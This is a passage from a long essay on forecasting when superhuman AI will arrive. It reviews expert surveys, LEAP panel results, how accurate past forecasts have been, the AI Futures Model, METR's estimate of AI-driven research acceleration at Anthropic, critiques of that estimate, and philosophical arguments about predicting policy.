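The instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" removes another kind of policy from the forecast, since a law against using AI in courts or hospitals would not affect whether machines could do the work. For 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, the organisers counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could manage it within a year "if they chose to", and told respondents to ignore whether it would. A company's decision to hold back at the last step therefore makes no difference to the date a task becomes feasible, but a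 long slowdown would, because it would delay the research that makes the last step possible.

The 2047 date is therefore a forecast conditional on policy, roughly for a world in which nobody stops AI research. The question about jobs had no such condition, so 2116 is closer to an unconditional forecast. Researchers may have expected something to disrupt AI development, which could explain the 69-year gap.

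A rough calculation suggests that disruption is unlikely to explain the gap between the forecasts for tasks and jobs. The forecast for tasks was 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, so it must have been near 30% by 2037, when the forecast for jobs was only 10%. If disruption were the sole difference and prevented automation altogether, respondents would have needed to see about a two-in-three chance of it by 2037. Nothing else in their answers suggests that they thought disruption was that likely, so wording is the better explanation.

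Grace and colleagues also asked how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade with half as much of various inputs. Respondents thought that a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress the most, and that halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least, though they considered every input important. If they were right, a policy that restricted computing would delay AI more than one that restricted hiring. But suspiciously many respondents answered 0% or 100%, and some of them probably misunderstood the question.

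### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, instead questions the same people roughly every month in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel began with 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. AI researchers make up a much smaller share of the panel than of the AI Impacts survey. Of the 277 experts who answered the second set of questions, 63 were computer scientists.

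In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists forecast AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a demanding definition of it. The system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must be able to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.

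The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. If it did, the median arrival year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% of cases in which AGI does not arrive this century. Multiplying the two answers puts those cases back:

| By the end of | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
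|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance of AGI passes 50% in about 2057. This is approximate because it combines the medians of two separate questions, but it shows that the panel considered AGI by mid-century somewhat less likely than not. The panel would presumably have given superintelligence by then an even lower chance.

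LEAP panelists were not told to assume that research would continue undisturbed, so their forecast includes the effects of policy. It is especially sensitive to policy because the milestone's definition requires the system to be commercially available. If a government let companies build AGI but forbade them to sell it, the milestone would not be reached. A heavy tax on computing could push the system's cost above the definition's limit. Neither measure would affect the milestone in the AI Impacts survey once machines could do the work.

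The forecast is also partly about expert opinion, because panelists estimated the chance that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI exists. The organisers therefore don't have to test a system in every occupation, but experts might be slow to agree, or might lower their standards after years of living with capable systems. An earlier question of this type caused confusion in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's first report. The average expert had forecast that 23% of panelists would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030, and the institute initially presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. It changed the wording after critics pointed out the difference.

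The institute also asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040, but its summary of the eighth wave leaves out the answers. The 20% chance of no AGI this century could therefore come mostly from technical doubts, expected regulation, or a belief that the panel will never agree.

### Putting a number on the slowdown

The Metaculus median of about 2033 also incorporates expected policy. It is more than a decade earlier than LEAP's, but the gap is weak evidence of which group expects more regulation, because the Metaculus milestone is easier to reach and the two groups are very different.

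A panel can avoid this problem by forecasting the slowdown separately. Macroscopic Ventures commissioned Swift Centre forecasters to do this for TED-AI, which is roughly AI at the level of top human experts. They estimated a 19% chance that deliberate pacing, either voluntary or ordered by the US government, would delay TED-AI by a year or more (Oscar, *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, December 2026).

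Oscar combined their figures, which also covered shorter and longer delays, with a timeline from the AI Futures Project that assumes no pacing. This made the median seven to nine months later. A simplified case shows why the effect is modest. Suppose there is a 19% chance of a delay so long that the AI does not arrive in the period, and otherwise no delay. The overall chance of arrival then reaches 50% when the chance without pacing reaches about 62%, because 0.81 × 0.62 is about 0.50. If progress is fast, the chance without pacing can rise from 50% to 62% within months.

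Like any all-in median, the new date combines scenarios with and without a slowdown. Oscar's calculation also assumes that pacing is equally likely whether AI arrives soon or late. In practice, a long timeline would give governments more chances to act, while very fast progress might frighten them into acting sooner.

Researchers' preferences may have shifted towards a slowdown. In the 2023 survey, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, and 38% said faster progress would. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions differ, so the size of the change is uncertain. Researchers' support could make a slowdown more likely, but they do not make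 the decision.

### How accurate the forecasters have been

Early predictions of human-level AI have a poor record. Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 dated predictions and found that the most common forecast was that it would arrive in 15 to 25 years. Experts and non-experts made similar predictions, and those still open at the time looked much like those that had already failed. The AI Impacts date of 2047 and LEAP's date of 2050 were each 24 years away when they were given. People have favored dates about this far off for decades, regardless of the state of the technology, though that doesn't make either date wrong.

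The errors on recent questions run in the opposite direction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which participants made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. The institute checked their answers in 2025, and its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups had underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks, which cover competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

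LEAP panelists have since made the same mistake. In late 2025 the median expert forecast that the best score on a set of very hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, though the set contained only 15 problems, so it had solved five.

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares a wider range of forecasts with 18 months of results. Todd writes about AI and sits on the LEAP panel, and some of the forecasts are his own. The table combines his comparisons with the institute's.

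| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hard programming problems | 33% by the end of 2030 (LEAP experts) | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (LEAP experts) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
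| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Large effects on output and employment | None yet (most forecasters) | None yet |

Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most and that AI experts did better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months usually took six to eighteen months. Todd also considers *AI 2027* one of the more accurate forecasts.

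He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often picked a number between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. On the curve he describes, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a low score can become a high one quickly.

His comparison is informal, and he had already argued publicly in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. The comparison also relies on benchmarks, on which companies have a strong incentive to do well. But most of the figures come from forecasts recorded beforehand, and the institute reached the same conclusion about its own panel.

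The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. The 2023 survey asked about solving long-standing open problems, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven for which a mathematical institute offered a million dollars each. Researchers expected AI to need 27 years. Todd reports that the median estimate in the 2024 edition was about 2054. AI solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026 and helped to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November.

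LEAP panelists came closer. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected their estimates of the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of these problems. The experts gave 60% by 2040. The event happened within roughly one year, and that timing counts against their forecast, though the outcome does not. Spread evenly over 15 years, a 60% chance is about 6% a year. If the panelists expected AI to improve over time, as they surely did, they must have thought success in the first year even less likely. Todd himself had given it 7% by the end of 2027.

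### Whether short-term errors carry over to mid-century

Forecasters' recent misses are nearly all in the same direction, across different groups and questions, which looks more like a shared mistake about the pace of AI progress than bad luck. If they have underestimated that pace, their long-range dates should be too late by a wider margin, because an error in a growth rate compounds. This is a good reason to think 2047 and 2050 are too late if nobody slows development down.

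It is harder to say how much too late the forecasts are. AI must master the hardest task before it can do every task better than people, and researchers have been bad at guessing which task that will be. In 2023 they thought AI would need 17 years to be able to install the wiring in a new house and 27 to solve a Millennium Prize Problem. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems, in three. If wiring or some other physical job turns out to be the last obstacle, that proof is little evidence of when AI will overcome it. The researchers' answers were also inconsistent, because they expected machines to beat people at every task in 2047, about three years before they expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize Problem.

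LEAP's definition of AGI excludes physical work, so the recent surprises are more relevant to it. But it also requires a system that is for sale, affordable and good at nearly every office job. In Todd's comparison, the most accurate forecasts were about the wider economy, where change has been slow. Given the benchmark results, a panelist could reasonably bring forward the date they expect capable AI by much more than the date they expect a cheap, general commercial product.

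Panelists seem to think along these lines. In the eighth wave, they repeated a forecast from nine months earlier of how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9. The average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. These changes are small, given that AI kept beating the panelists' forecasts during those months. Either the panelists correctly judged that benchmarks are weak evidence about 2040, or they were again adjusting too slowly.

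The institute hopes to find out which panelists are most accurate on short-term questions and then see what they believe about other topics. That would help if the same skill applies to both, but the results so far give some reason for doubt. Superforecasters made larger errors than experts in Todd's comparison, yet in the eighth wave they gave an earlier date for AGI. Giving more weight to the experts because they forecast benchmarks better would therefore move the AGI date later, although the benchmark errors themselves suggest moving it earlier.

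The benchmark results measure only how well panelists predict AI progress, but an all-in forecast for 2050 also requires good judgement about governments. No government stopped AI development during the months that Todd examined, so a panelist who expected strict regulation and one who expected none could have earned the same score. LEAP has begun to collect forecasts of policy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a ninth wave in which panelists predicted when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model.

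## Models of AI research and their dates without a slowdown

Survey respondents rarely show how they reached a date. Forecasters who build a model must state their assumptions, so others can change one and see how far the date moves. The main models treat AI development as an industry that turns computing power and research into better AI.

### Two earlier models

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. She used biology as a rough guide. Her low estimate was the roughly 10²⁴ operations a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. Her very high estimate was the perhaps 10⁴¹ operations performed by the nervous systems of all the animals in our evolutionary history. Her other "biological anchors" fell in between. She weighted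 these estimates and worked out when a developer could afford the computation, given cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets. Her median date was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

Like Kurzweil, Cotra started from an estimate of the brain's computing power, but she counted the computation needed to train a system and allowed for better software. She did not model AI speeding up AI research.

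Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added that feedback in 2023. In his model, AI gradually takes over tasks across the economy, including improving chips and algorithms, so progress speeds up before AI can do everything. He mainly wanted to know how long it would take to go from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. His median estimate was about three years.

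Neither model has a variable for regulation. Anyone who expects a limit on computing can enter slower growth in spending and get a later date, but the models don't estimate how likely such a limit is. Their published dates are therefore best read as dates without a slowdown.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project released its own model in December 2025 and has revised it several times. It concentrates on AI research itself and starts from a quantity called effective compute:

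effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

If a company trains a system with ten times as much computing and algorithms three times as efficient, effective compute rises thirtyfold. The model assumes that AI ability depends on effective compute. In the August 2026 version, each tenfold increase adds a fixed number of points to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks. The AI Futures Project put the leading score at 161 that month, rising by 15 points a year.

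Software efficiency improves through research, which the model represents roughly like this:

research effort = experiments completed × research taste

Researchers need code and computing power to run experiments. As AI does more of the coding, a company can run more experiments, though chips still limit the number. This stage ends with the automated coder, an AI system that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers.

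Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Lifland's median estimate is that a top researcher's taste is worth about four times a median researcher's. AI gains taste as effective compute grows, until it outdoes the best human researchers and counts as a superhuman AI researcher.

Better AI does more and better research, which makes software more efficient and so improves AI further. But new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and experiments need chips. The speed-up fades unless the gains from better AI outweigh both obstacles. If they do, progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed stock of chips, and the result is an intelligence explosion.

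The model has two later milestones. Top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence must exceed the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional. The forecasters give each uncertain input a range of values and run many simulations to get a probability for each date.

Governments could change some of these inputs by limiting the chips available for training or experiments, or by making it harder to hire researchers. They could also forbid companies to use their best systems on AI research, which would weaken the feedback directly. They could not change how fast ideas get harder to find, how much effective compute an automated coder needs, or how quickly taste improves as systems grow. The model now simulates each training run, partly to estimate the effect of limits on computing.

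### Dating the automated coder

The hardest input to estimate is the effective compute an automated coder needs. Until August 2026 the group relied on METR's "time horizon", which is the length of software task that AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. But nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite time horizon would be enough.

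Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other methods in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, to a level they think an automated coder would bring. The other, which they prefer, uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

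Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows the effect of changing one of his estimates at a time.

| Assumption | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median estimates | May 2028 |
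| Uplift is already 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026 | September 2027 |
| Uplift is only 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | Spring 2030 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| An automated coder requires an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

Uncertainty about how much AI helps today moves the date here by over two and a half years, far more than uncertainty about how much an automated coder would help. Companies could in principle measure how much AI helps today.

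All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found reassuring. But the same people chose the inputs for each, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the inputs had been chosen independently. They acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously confirming their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his own inputs.

### From AI 2027 to August 2026

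The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, appeared in April 2025. Lifland said in AXRP's podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that people often talked about an AI takeover without working out what one would look like, and that the scenario was meant to fill that gap. It gives dates and numbers for each step, drawing on separate forecasts of when AI would automate coding and how fast AI would progress after that. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027.

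The model behind it gave December 2028 for a "superhuman coder", a slightly harder milestone than the automated coder. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he allowed for unknown mistakes in the model.

The new December 2025 model gave later dates, mostly because its makers now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. The dates then moved earlier twice in eight months.

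| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues said that coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder needed from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady doubling time of four months, this lower requirement alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

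No government adopted or dropped a slowdown during these months, so policy does not explain the revisions. But the forecasters' documentation implied that their dates allowed for non-technical delays, while some forecasters assumed there would be none. Readers who compared the earlier dates could not tell exactly which assumption applied. Since August, the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts on the assumption that companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

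### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* is specific enough for its authors to check against events. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the measurable quantities were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised the figure to about 75% in July, and in August the group gave a range of 70–90%.

The measures behind the average differ widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at an annual rate of about $20 billion rather than $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion months later than predicted. Time horizons were advancing at either 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace, depending on which curve counts as the prediction, because the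 graph the group originally published contained an error.

AI's contribution to AI research was well behind the forecast, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of it for the start of 2025. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the start.

The scenario was less accurate about politics. In it, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together and prioritizes acquiring computing power by mid-2026. The group isn't expert on China but thinks it would probably have heard if this had happened.

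Kokotajlo also uses the grading to forecast when the automated coder would arrive: mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, or early 2028 at 60%. This method assumes that events will keep following the scenario, only more slowly.

### METR's estimate at Anthropic

The largest revision followed a single report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, conducted about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and the use of AI. They estimated that recent progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as progress between March 2024 and October 2025, with 1.3 to 3 times as fast also plausible.

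Most of the public evidence is about AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny, reports that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4.

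METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thought other factors had probably contributed when progress first accelerated in late 2025. AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw signs that it soon might.

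METR wrote that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which an outside modeller would need. METR did disclose where it had relied on redacted evidence, and it accepted no payment from Anthropic. It also publicly disagreed with the company, writing in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that models from July might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. These are good reasons to take METR's judgement seriously, but outsiders still cannot check the 80% figure on which the forecasts depend.

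### What a doubling implies

A company that progresses twice as fast because of AI must be doing much more than twice as much research. Cotra (2026) derives this step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She is now at METR but did not work on the report or see the redacted evidence.

1. Effective compute grows through both training compute and software. If training compute grows no faster than before, software must supply all the extra growth. Software progress must then be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up.
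2. Software progress depends on labour and on computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and research effort is the square root of their product, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace for months takes more labour still, perhaps ten times the original amount.

Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. She considers the number very uncertain. But in August Kokotajlo's median estimate of the uplift in coding was a factor of 2, and he cited a private estimate of 1.7 by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt for AI research labour as a whole. Either those estimates were far too low, or something in Cotra's chain or METR's estimate is too high.

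Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's figures that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In *AI 2027*, a speed-up that large comes five months later. AI's contribution to AI research had been well behind the scenario in February but was ahead of it by November. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the group's most aggressive, the probability of such a speed-up by then was less than 4%. The result was also surprising because the group had lengthened its timelines in December 2025 mainly on the expectation that AI would help less before full automation.

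Others were surprised too, including Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Mowshowitz was not surprised, because Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 about six weeks earlier. He thinks many forecasters gave too little weight to what the companies were already telling them.

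### The update of 10 November 2026

Lifland and colleagues responded with several quick forecasts of the superhuman AI researcher, all of which assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
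| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Davidson, if AI can keep accelerating without more chips | 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

They all concluded that the milestone would probably come in 2027, and they gave TED-AI, which could automate all white-collar work, a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Lifland's forecast changed more, since he had expected even an easier milestone, the automated coder, in January 2030.

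The February 2027 date needs the most caution. The group got it by discarding every simulation that did not match METR's estimate. In Kokotajlo's August version, fewer than one in 25 simulations matched, so the date comes from a small and unusual subset.

Anyone who trusted that version should also have asked whether METR's estimate was wrong. If the model gave a 1.7-fold speed-up a 4% chance beforehand, METR's report would have to be 24 times as likely with that speed-up as without it to raise the chance to 50%. Anyone who thinks the model was badly wrong needs less evidence, but also has little reason to trust what its remaining simulations predict for 2027. Lifland and colleagues had not determined where the model went wrong when they published. When they also required a smaller, 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the model's predicted date moved later.

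The simple extrapolations avoid this problem, and most still give a date of 2027. But they are far from independent, since nearly all rely on recent data from one company.

### Other explanations for the faster pace

Several critics accept that Anthropic sped up but doubt that AI was the main cause. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist set out one alternative after METR's report, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's scores on the ECI began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which companies train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025, perhaps because it got the same benefit later. On this account, each company sped up once, and nobody should expect a further doubling.

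Some evidence supports this. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers also fits a company catching up with its rivals, although METR offered other explanations, such as Anthropic tuning its models less to benchmarks.

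METR replied in part that it never attributed the whole episode to AI. Its 80% figure refers to the current acceleration, and it agreed that other factors had probably mattered in late 2025. Its reasons for thinking AI has since become the main cause are redacted, so the public evidence is not enough to decide between the two accounts.

The shape of the graph doesn't settle the question either. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the public models alone could suggest a single jump with Claude Mythos, which is a larger Anthropic model, and no lasting change in pace. Unreleased models make that reading hard to defend. However, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's data in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits quite well. That would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one than METR's.

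METR ruled out faster growth in the computing used for training. Tadepalli (2026), who had at first endorsed METR's findings, suggests in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that Anthropic may instead have given its researchers much more computing for experiments. Under the square-root rule in Cotra's calculation, doubling the computing for experiments halves the extra labour needed for a given speed-up, so some of the uplift she attributes to AI could have come from chips. Davidson, by contrast, assumes that computing has not grown faster. Anthropic could resolve the disagreement by publishing how much computing its experiments use.

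### Staff estimates of uplift

Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026, and Cotra cites informal reports of about 12 by November. She notes that the later figure closely matches her own estimate of 10.

People are not good at judging how much AI speeds them up. When METR (2026) timed experienced open-source programmers with and without early-2025 AI, tasks took them 19% longer with it. In a later experiment, returning participants took 18% less time with AI and new ones 4% less, which corresponds to uplifts of about 1.2 and 1.04, but both ranges of uncertainty included no effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because programmers who relied most on AI were less willing to take part and work without it. It also warned that the very high speed-ups some programmers reported could be unreliable.

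METR (2026) reviewed one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports and found that a staff survey offered little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish the wording of the question behind the 4x figure and how long people spent answering it.

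The amount of code that staff produce is a less subjective measure, though it is hard to interpret. In July, METR (2026) considered a researcher who used to spend half their time coding and now produces eight times as much code. A standard economic formula raises the increase in code to the power of the share of time spent coding, which gives 8^0.5, or an uplift of about 2.8. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. It falls further if AI writes longer code to do the same job, or code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

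Lifland and colleagues defended the surveys in August, arguing that if employees always exaggerate by the same proportion, the reported uplift can still show roughly how fast the real uplift is growing. That is reasonable as long as the proportion stays the same, but enthusiasm for AI inside the company may well have grown as the AI became more capable.

Benchmarks cannot easily replace these reports. Anthropic's models increasingly score too close to the maximum on the company's own tests for the results to show much further improvement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

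### Bottlenecks

Some economists expected AI to have little effect on the pace of research without a matching increase in computing, because researchers would have to wait for their experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's result rules out the strongest version of this view, since extra labour has already roughly doubled the pace. If Tadepalli is right about computing for experiments, the result rules out much less.

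Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research considerably sooner than he did before, but he is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating until it reached superintelligence. The extra labour may later run short of computing power, and some algorithms may be discoverable only on larger systems than companies can yet train. He thinks an intelligence explosion "still could go either way". Even without one, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

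Tadepalli's main objection concerns what happens after AI masters AI research. The AI Futures Model treats TED-AI as a further research milestone that a superhuman AI researcher would help reach. People with longer timelines often think that other professions require data that AI research cannot supply, such as records of how work in those fields turns out. METR studied only AI research, so its findings should not change their minds on this point.

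Mowshowitz expects a superhuman AI researcher to build more general systems quickly. That follows if only better algorithms are missing, but this is disputed. Even so, a superhuman researcher might find ways for AI to learn from much less data. Tadepalli's argument is therefore a stronger reason to doubt the 2027 date for TED-AI than to expect a delay of decades. It gives no reason to doubt the date for the superhuman AI researcher.

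The modellers also make some allowance for obstacles they have left out. Lifland suspects that a shortage of good data would lengthen his timeline a little. In August, Halstead's results from the model were a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, but he lowered these to 60% and 80%. In a quarter of cases he also assumed that getting from an automated coder to TED-AI would take at least six months, because real research has sequential steps that the model omits.

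### How far the date moves with policy fixed

In December 2025, Lifland's median date for the automated coder was early 2032. Eleven months later, he thought a harder milestone would probably be reached in 2027, so his timeline had shortened by more than four years without any change in policy. In *AI 2040*, an international agreement delays superintelligence by about a decade, so technical opinion has shifted within one year by nearly half as much as a major treaty would shift the date.

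The dates could easily move back toward the August forecasts, because most of the revision since then depends on where Anthropic's actual rate of progress falls within METR's range. If Anthropic is progressing only 1.3 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has made progress about 1.24 times as fast. Greenblatt expected roughly that before the report, so it would give little reason to abandon the August forecasts. If Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before, 2027 is plausible.

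Forecasters who share a model and an assumption about policy can also differ widely in how sure they are about dates. In August, Kokotajlo's middle 80% for the automated coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, Halstead's from January 2027 to January 2050, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. All three thought it could arrive within a year, but only Kokotajlo was confident that it would arrive by the early 2030s.

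## Theoretical arguments about forecasting what people will choose

The modellers' dates hold only if nobody slows AI development. Forecasting when superhuman AI will actually arrive also requires forecasting what governments and companies will decide. Since at least the 1920s, philosophers and economists have argued over whether anyone can forecast such decisions, however good the data. If nobody can, better surveys and models will not make a forecast of the actual arrival date trustworthy.

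### Popper and the growth of knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper wrote *The Poverty of Historicism* against thinkers such as Marx, who he believed had claimed to know where history was going. In his 1957 preface, he said he could now refute them "for strictly logical reasons". *Can we predict the future course of history?*, an essay on the book, sets out his argument:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history.
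2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Popper's reason for that step was that anyone who could say today what scientists will discover in 2035 would already have discovered it.

A forecast of when superhuman AI will arrive is a prediction about the growth of knowledge, even if policy is held fixed, because researchers would still have to make the discoveries. Popper's argument against such predictions applies to the content of a discovery, not its timing, so a forecast of the date may be wrong but does not contradict itself. The LEAP experts who gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 didn't need to know the proof. Similarly, a modeller who extends the trend in software efficiency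 predicts that researchers will find better algorithms without saying what they are.

Timing is easier to predict when progress comes from many small improvements, because early and late ones tend to average out. If superhuman AI depends on one missing idea, a forecaster has much less evidence to use and should spread the probability over many more years.

Popper's conclusion also concerns predictions of what will happen, whereas a timeline gives only probabilities. A Mises Wire article on his argument mentions a similar defence of Marx, that he described tendencies rather than inevitable events. A follower of Popper could reply that a probability needs some basis too, and that new knowledge is by definition unlike anything in the record. This is a good reason to distrust a precise figure, but it doesn't prove that every figure is worthless. People can check forecasters' figures against events,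 as Todd and the Forecasting Research Institute have done.

Popper accepted some social predictions, such as an economist's prediction of what will follow under stated conditions. A policy-conditional forecast has that form, but both the forecast and the choice of policy still depend on future discoveries. A government's decision in 2029 may depend on whether researchers have by then found convincing evidence that AI is dangerous, or a reliable way to make it safe. Nobody in 2026 can know what researchers will find, but a forecaster can still judge how likely each discovery is.

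### Public and private predictions

A forecast can also change the decision it describes. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces this problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone. He reasoned that an authoritative forecast would change what people did, and so change the economy it described. Similarly, a prediction that a road will be clear can draw enough drivers to fill it. Publishing a high probability of superhuman AI might frighten governments into slowing its development, which would make the published figure too high.

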